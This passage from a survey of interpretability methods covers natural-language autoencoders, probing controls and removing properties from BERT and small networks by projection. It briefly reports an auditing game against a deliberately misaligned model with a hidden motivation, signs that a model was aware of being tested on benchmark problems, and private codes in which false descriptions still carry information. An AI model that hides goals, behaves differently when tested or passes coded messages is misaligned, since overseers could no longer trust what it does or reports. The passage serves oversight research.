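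Both models start as copies of the target and first learn from text summaries that Claude wrote. This training typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. For three Claude models, the final FVE was between 0.6 and 0.8.

A false description can still allow a good reconstruction. Suppose the verbalizer describes every text about law as a text about music, and every text about music as a text about law. The reconstructor can learn to swap them back. The verbalizer can also add false details that the reconstructor ignores, and the reward doesn't penalize them. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, not that it describes the activation correctly.

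*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how often a description could be used to pick the right activation out of 40. The success rate was 95.0% with accurate descriptions and 94.9% with descriptions that had one falsified claim.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training objective does not require a description to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. They base their case for the method on other evidence.

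Some of the evidence comes from interventions. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activations at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, and passed both descriptions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two reconstructions to Claude's activations, the new rhyme appeared about half the time. In another experiment, a prompt rewarded even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, even though the edit didn't specify which number to give. Šekrst and Geld object that the edit supplies new content, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt announcing the penalty. If they are right, the reconstructor can add something to the activations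 that affects the model, but the experiment doesn't establish whether the verbalizer had correctly described a belief.

In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it answered. This led the researchers to search for training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers. They found some, so they could confirm the cause without relying on the descriptions.

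In an auditing game, an AI agent had to uncover the hidden motivation of a model that Anthropic had deliberately misaligned. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with descriptions of the model's activations and less than 3% without them, in both cases with no access to the model's training data. However, the verbalizer had started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights contained knowledge of the hidden motivation. An auditor needn't care whether a correct clue came from those weights or from the activations, but the difference matters a great deal for a claim about what the activations contain.

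In 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the descriptions indicated awareness of being tested, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Such mentions were more frequent when the researchers steered the model towards this awareness, and tended to be rarer when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that encodes artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would behave the same way. Noël's word counts raised the same doubt about ordinary probes.

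Reconstruction quality does give some evidence of whether a description's claims are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from descriptions harmed reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones. The difference was too noisy for checking individual claims, so they recommend reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens.

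### Gist and private codes

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, identifies two ways in which an autoencoder can reconstruct well while its individual claims are unreliable. One is to convey only the gist of the text. Dingeto tested a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B by replacing one claim at a time with a false alternative and measuring how much the reconstruction deteriorated. The score was

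$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\cos(\hat{h},h) - \text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}}$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction and the floor is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations from the wrong texts. The original descriptions scored 0.84. Only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims lowered the score by more than 0.05 when Dingeto changed them. Paraphrasing the whole description left the score at 0.75, but hiding its content words reduced it to 0.04.

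The 2% is a lower bound because the test often misses information that is present. Dingeto also infers that most of the specific facts are missing from the activations, since linear probes recovered them only about a third as accurately as the gist. Different texts lead to different activations, so "missing" here should mean that linear probes can't read the facts.

The other way is a private code, in which the verbalizer uses false wording that the reconstructor has learned to map to something true. To detect such codes, Dingeto trained small language models on stories built from templates, so that the correct content was always known. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The description put her at a market with a mirror and still scored 0.94. Changing either false word made the reconstruction worse, so the reconstructor relied on both. Such codes appeared in all five runs with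 standard training. An independent reconstructor, which had never trained on this verbalizer's descriptions, was mostly unaffected by the false words but still responded to true ones.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French, and found only small drops in FVE. This rules out codes that depend on exact wording. It might not catch a code like Dingeto's, because translating "market" keeps the same false meaning. But Dingeto found these codes only in small models, not in the released autoencoder.

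Training can also make descriptions less accurate. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that standard training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but added unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, by contrast, had found a roughly constant rate of false claims. Lek and colleagues replaced standard training with training for descriptions that distinguish between distributions of possible activations, which kept the gains in usefulness and limited the growth of unsupported details.

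### Making the target easier to read

Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the target. During its training, small linear classifiers read the activations at one layer and predict content that the researcher has chosen in advance. The target then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifiers}}$$

where $w$ sets the importance of the second term. In the story models, newly trained verbalizers then reported the chosen content almost perfectly, and the private codes disappeared.

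The results were weaker for Pythia with 160 million weights, where the chosen content was whether each of 64 words had occurred recently. Newly trained probes detected the words with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 in a model without RECAP. But only 44% to 46% of the words the verbalizer reported were correct, up from 6%. Dingeto therefore recommends checking the reported words with a probe, which ranked correct words above incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.96.

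The benefit didn't extend to words outside the chosen set, and most of it disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers. RECAP also can't show what an existing model's activations contain, because it changes them.

### What would play the part of a control task

A researcher could give a reader an ordinary control task by assigning each word a random label and training the reader to report it. This would measure how much the reader can memorise during training, but not what it already knew. With Li and colleagues' shuffled facts, the target learns arbitrary facts and the reader doesn't, so the reader could get them only from the target. A high score would therefore be a good sign, whereas on a control task it is a warning that the probe learned the labels during training.

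Researchers have run several related controls:

| Control | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text in place of activations | Whether the reader needs the target | Li and colleagues: text did as well or better on average. Bauer and colleagues: activations did better on backtracking |
| Facts known only to the target | Whether the reader reports the target's knowledge | Li and colleagues: little or no success. Karvonen and colleagues: 21% of secret words |
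| Activations from the wrong text | Whether a reconstruction fits its own activation | Dingeto: similarity fell to zero |
| Independent reconstructor | Whether a description relies on a private code | Dingeto: codes in all five runs on small models |
| Random descriptions in training | How much the verbalizer learns from the real pairing | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues: used to choose how strongly to inject activations |

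Karvonen and colleagues also gave their reader the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's on the same prompt. Subtracting removes much of the prompt's contribution, so the reader has less text to infer an answer from. In one case, the reader's output correctly identified that the model had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice, although the prompt was innocuous.

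For autoencoders, the text-only control is to reconstruct the activation from the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports this control for a version whose verbalizer receives activations from 12 consecutive tokens. A reconstructor trained on only the text of those 12 tokens reached an FVE of 0.64, against about 0.8 for the autoencoder. Dingeto had found a much larger gap on a different scale, with a score of 0.27 for the raw text and 0.84 for the description, but that reconstructor was trained on descriptions, not raw text. Dingeto thinks this explains only part of the gap, but the later result suggests that a fair text-only baseline needs a reconstructor trained on raw text.

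## Information that can be decoded but is not used

The controls described so far can show that a probe isn't just memorising words or picking up a correlated cue, but they don't show that the network uses the information. Suppose a network holds the tense of a sentence in a single activation, and the next layer multiplies that activation by zero. A probe with one weight would read the tense perfectly, but the tense would not affect the network's output.

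To test whether a network uses a property, as Harding's second criterion requires, researchers must change something and observe the effect. They have trained networks on tasks for which a property is useless, and they have removed properties from trained networks.

### Properties that a task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From the roughly 393,000 sentence pairs in MultiNLI, they kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. They trained a comparison network on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses, then repeated the procedure for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural.

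An MLP probe then predicted each property from the networks' activations for new sentences. The words that reveal the property differed between the probe's training and test data, so memorising them would not have helped. In each pair of accuracies, the first is for the network trained on mixed sentences and the second is for the network trained with the property held constant. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

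| Network | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 / 82.2 | 76.6 / 75.7 | 75.5 / 74.4 |
| Recurrent, average over words | 82.9 / 82.8 | 79.5 / 78.8 | 76.1 / 75.5 |
| Recurrent, last state | 80.4 / 78.4 | 81.5 / 78.9 | 72.7 / 72.8 |

Making a property useless barely affected how well the probe could read it. Much of the information came from the word vectors, which other researchers had trained on a large amount of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 83.7% to 60.1% for the network that sums word vectors. Even then, accuracy was almost the same whether or not tense had varied in the training data.

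The tense in the restricted dataset was not perfectly constant, since the automatic sorting agreed with existing tense labels only 89% of the time. A second experiment avoided this problem by using artificial strings. The network received two strings of the letters "a" and "b" and had to classify whether they began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" into half of the strings, at a random place after the first letter, so that it did not affect the correct answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance. Smaller networks did the task equally well but gave lower probe scores, which suggests that networks with spare capacity retain information the task does not require.

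### Removing a property by projection

For a network that already exists, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing the property from the activations and measuring how the network's behaviour changes. They used a method called iterative nullspace projection. It begins with a linear probe, whose weights $w$ define a direction in the space of activations. Subtracting each activation vector's component along that direction gives

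$$h' = h - \frac{w^{\top}h}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

For example, if $w = (3,4)$ and $h = (2,1)$, then $w^{\top}h$ is 10 and $\|w\|^2$ is 25, so the method subtracts $0.4 \times (3,4)$ from $h$ and leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$. The probe's weighted sum is now zero for this vector and every other vector treated this way, so the probe can no longer tell them apart.

A new probe trained on the altered activations may still succeed by using other directions, so the researcher removes its direction too and repeats this until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. A probe with several labels has a row of weights for each label, so one round can remove many directions. Finally, she removes all these directions while the network is running and lets the remaining layers finish the computation.

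Deleting many directions can damage a network regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted an equal number of random directions. They made both kinds of deletion in the last layer of BERT, which has 768 activations per word, and measured how often BERT predicted the right word. The input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy was high before any deletion.

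| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | BERT, intact | BERT, property removed | BERT, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
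| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probe identified the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, yet removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between how accurately a probe could decode a property and how much removing it affected BERT, though six properties are too few to rule out a correlation.

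They also conclude that BERT needs dependency labels, but the evidence for this is weak. They removed 738 of the activation vector's 768 directions, leaving only 30, and random removal did nearly as much damage. When they hid the word so that BERT had to predict it from context, both kinds of removal reduced accuracy to the same 4.67%, which by their own rule is no evidence that BERT uses dependency labels.

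The result for the 12 broad parts of speech is much stronger. With the word hidden, removing part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 54.6%. Accuracy fell most for grammatical words, from 78.0% to 4.3% for conjunctions such as "and" and from 82.3% to 16.6% for determiners such as "the". For nouns, it fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In some sentences, BERT predicted "rotate" in place of "and", and "final" in place of "a", after the removal.

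Removing a property can also remove others that correlate with it. To check this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back as extra inputs and retrained the output layer. With the word visible, accuracy for the 12 tags rose to 97.3%, higher than for intact BERT. But the extra inputs and retraining added 3 to 4 points even when nothing had been removed, so 97 or 98% is a fairer standard for full recovery. Accuracy for dependency labels reached only 73.8%, which suggests that removing them had also destroyed much other information.

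The method removes only what linear probes can read, so later layers might still use the property in a non-linear form or reconstruct it from other words. When Elazar and colleagues removed the 12 tags from any of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, new probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. A small effect on behaviour may therefore mean that the network recovered the property, rather than that it doesn't use it.

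### Singular and plural in BERT

Predicting an arbitrary word may or may not require a given property. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) chose a task that requires grammatical number. In "The boy that holds the keys [hidden verb] to the movies", BERT should give "goes" a higher probability than "go", which requires using the information that "boy" is singular.

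They first used linear probes to estimate the usable information about grammatical number, meaning how much of the uncertainty about number a linear probe can remove. For nouns, this information was close to the maximum at every layer. At the position of the hidden verb, it started at zero, because the same marker replaces singular and plural verbs, and rose to nearly the maximum by the middle layers.

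They then removed grammatical number by iterative projection, one layer at a time, either from the subject noun or from the hidden verb's position. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy BERT lost on the agreement task.

| Layer | Noun: directions removed | Noun: points lost | Hidden verb: directions removed | Hidden verb: points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 32 | 1 | 4 |
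| 3 | 70 | 29 | 26 | 1 |
| 6 | 48 | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| 7 | 52 | 9 | 44 | 0 |
| 8 | 64 | 4 | 24 | 0 |
| 9 | 39 | 0 | 22 | 9 |
| 10 | 22 | 0 | 22 | 29 |
| 11 | 39 | 0 | 26 | 33 |
| 12 | 26 | 0 | 33 | 23 |

Removing equally many random directions cost at most 6 points, and nothing at most layers.

At layer 10, a probe can still decode the noun's number almost perfectly, but removing this information has no effect on the verb. The amount of usable information for nouns is nearly the same at layers 3 and 10, so measuring it does not reveal this change in use. Lasri and colleagues conclude that the information moves from the noun to the verb's position during the first eight layers, after which BERT no longer uses it at the noun.

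At layer 8, removing number information lowers BERT's score by 4 points at the noun and not at all at the verb, so a researcher who tested only that layer might wrongly conclude that BERT hardly uses number. The effect is probably small because several positions hold the information by then, and BERT can do without any one of them. Another experiment by Lasri and colleagues supports this explanation. BERT lost only about 10 points when they blocked information from passing directly from the noun to the verb's position, but up to 40 when they blocked it from passing from the noun to any other word. Much of the information must therefore reach the verb through other words.

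They also removed the directions found on nouns from the hidden verb's activations, and those found on verbs from the noun's. Neither removal had much effect, although each set of directions encodes number in its own part of speech. BERT evidently encodes the number of nouns and verbs separately. A probe trained on both would not have shown this, because it could decode number from either.

### Why removing one direction is not enough

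*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that removing only the first probe's direction usually leaves the property in the activations, so the effect on accuracy doesn't establish whether the network needs the property. Many researchers take this shortcut and treat a large loss of accuracy as evidence that the network needs the property, and no loss as evidence that it doesn't.

Jiang trained small networks with four layers and 128 activations on three tasks that require keeping track of something through a sequence:

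- In the parity task, the network reads zeros and ones and reports at each step whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.
- In the permutation task, each symbol either swaps two of three objects or rotates all three, and the network reports which of the six possible arrangements they are now in.
- In the bracket task, the network reports how many brackets are still open, up to ten.

The probes predicted the same labels that the networks had learned to output. A good test of use should therefore show that the networks depend on information about those labels, at least in the last layer.

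On parity and permutations, removing one direction reduced the networks' accuracy by between 0 and 4.9%. (An appendix gives larger losses for parity, of 19% and 32%, so the exact size is uncertain.) On brackets, it reduced one network's accuracy by about a third. But when Jiang retrained the probes after the removal, across 60 trained networks, 58 of the new probes scored within 0.02 of the original.

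Jiang explains this with a label $y$ stored twice, so that $h = (y,y)$. If the probe reads only the first entry, removing the probe's direction leaves $(0,y)$, and a new probe can still read the label from the second entry. A network that uses the first entry will now fail, but one that uses the second will be unaffected.

The example depends on the probe ignoring one of the copies. If the probe weighted them equally, removing its direction would remove both. But a property can survive even when the probe uses both copies, because the direction that best predicts a label is often not the direction along which the activations differ between labels. Jiang's probes, like many others, first rescale each entry of the activations to have the same variance. Suppose $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and $h = (y,2y)$. After rescaling, the two entries are identical and the probe weights them equally. On the original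 scale, the probe's direction is $(2,1)$. Removing this direction from $h$ leaves $(-0.6y, 1.2y)$, from which a new probe can still read $y$ perfectly.

The fix is to keep removing directions until a retrained probe fails, as Elazar and colleagues did. It also involves reporting how well the last probe does and comparing the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. Jiang measured damage as the fraction of the network's advantage over guessing that was lost, so 1 means the network did no better than guessing. These are some of the results, averaged over four runs. LSTM is an older recurrent design, and Mamba-2 is a newer one that also updates a running state.

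| Task | Network | Directions removed | Accuracy of a new probe | Damage | Damage from random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 96 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Parity | Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Parity | LSTM | 100 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Permutations | Transformer | 96 | 0.19 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Permutations | Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Brackets | Transformer | 100 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.59 |

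The networks depend on these directions, so the near-zero losses from removing a single one were misleading. For brackets, removing 100 of 128 directions is too many for a fair comparison, because removing 100 random directions also did great damage. When only 32 were removed, the damage to the transformer was 0.83, compared with 0.04 for 32 random directions.

However, the removal was often incomplete. In 12 of the 15 combinations of task and network, at least some runs reached the limit of 100 directions before a new probe fell to chance. In the LSTM, a new probe could still decode parity with 86% accuracy. By Jiang's argument, the damage to the LSTM shows that the deleted directions matter, but not that the network failed because it lost the parity information.

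A probe at chance does not prove that the information has been removed either. In one run of Mamba, the predecessor of Mamba-2, removing 23 directions from the last layer reduced a new linear probe's accuracy on parity to 51%, but the network still solved the task. The network's answer is the parity, so the last layer must still have contained it in a form the probe missed.

Jiang also ran a shuffled-label control that gave each sequence the whole series of labels from another sequence. The control probes did no better than guessing the most common label for each position, which is about 24% accurate for brackets, while the real probes reached 100%. Jiang calls this a selectivity test, after Hewitt and Liang, but like other shuffled-label controls, it can't measure how much a probe memorises. It does show that position explains little of the real probes' success, because the shuffled labels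 keep their positions.

In larger networks, choosing a layer by probe accuracy can miss the layer where removing the probe's direction does the most damage. Jiang fine-tuned a 24-layer Mamba model with 130 million weights on the bracket task. Probe accuracy peaked at 99% in the last layer, where removing the probe's direction reduced the model's lead over guessing by 0.7%. Doing the same four layers earlier reduced it by 46%. Removing one direction shows how sensitive the model is at that layer, but it doesn't test whether the model needs the information.

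### Authorship that the answers don't reflect

Removal tests check whether a model's behaviour depends on a property that a probe can read. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, instead asked language models directly whether a German text had been written by a person or an AI, and compared their answers with a probe's. He used six open-weight models, each before and after post-training, the stages that turn a text-predicting model into an assistant.

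For each text, Laubrock took the difference between the log probabilities that the model gave to the answers "AI" and "human", and measured how well this score separated the two kinds of text:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Guessing gives 0, and a value of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76. A negative value means that the model tended to consider human texts more AI-like than AI texts. A general bias towards answering "human" can't produce this, because it shifts the scores of all texts equally. The table gives medians over the models.

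| Texts | Probe | Answers before post-training | Answers after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.22 | −0.71 |
| Newspaper articles | 2.66 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | 0.22 | −0.03 |

Averaged over the six model families, post-training lowered $d'$ by 0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.56.

The probes are weaker evidence about what the models represent than the title suggests. Classifiers that used only word frequencies did as well as the probes or better, with a $d'$ of 1.73 on the chat messages and nearly perfect scores on the other texts. A probe trained on newspaper articles also tended to rank chat messages the wrong way round, so at least some of the models had no single direction for AI authorship that worked for every kind of text. The probes may have learned only which words and styles the AI used in each collection.

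The comparison also favours the probes because they trained on labelled examples from the same collection, while the models' prompts didn't specify which cues to look for. When Laubrock put 16 labelled examples in the prompt, the models' answers improved reliably in 8 of 11 tests on chat messages. Part of the gap therefore came from the models' lack of information about what the cues meant.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to one model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but were reversed on chat messages, where they followed the scores of the probe trained on news. The model had learned to use cues in its activations that were wrong for chat messages.

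Post-training can also close the gap between what probes can decode and what a model's answers reflect. In every model, probes could decode almost perfectly whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, but several models' answers didn't reflect this until after post-training.

### Features of the data or of the computation

Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research made a more general objection in their 2025 post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. Methods such as sparse autoencoders look for structure in a layer's activations, but some of that structure comes from the data, and the network's later computations may not use it. The activations alone aren't enough to determine which structure the network uses, so these methods may describe features of the activations and miss the features the model computes with.

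When a network processes Ravichander and colleagues' strings, its activations contain information about whether a string has a "c" in it, although the network's task never involves this. A method that looks for structure in the activations could therefore report it as a feature. Untrained networks are a more extreme case, because their activations reflect the structure of the text before the network has learned to use it.

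One reply is that studying activations can be the first step of a longer procedure. Elazar and colleagues describe their method as an extension of probing: they use a probe to find candidate directions and an intervention to test them. Lasri and colleagues found the directions for grammatical number using only activations and labels, then removed them to see at which layers BERT depended on them. The objection would apply only to researchers who stop after the first step.

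A removal test answers only part of the objection, because it can confirm that a set of directions matters without showing that the network treats them as a unit. Suppose a network uses two quantities separately, and a method reports their sum as one feature. Removing the sum would disturb both quantities and harm the network's performance, so the feature would pass the test. Jiang accepts a similar limit: the directions a network uses for a property may differ from those a probe reads, and if the two sets overlap, removing one will also damage the other.
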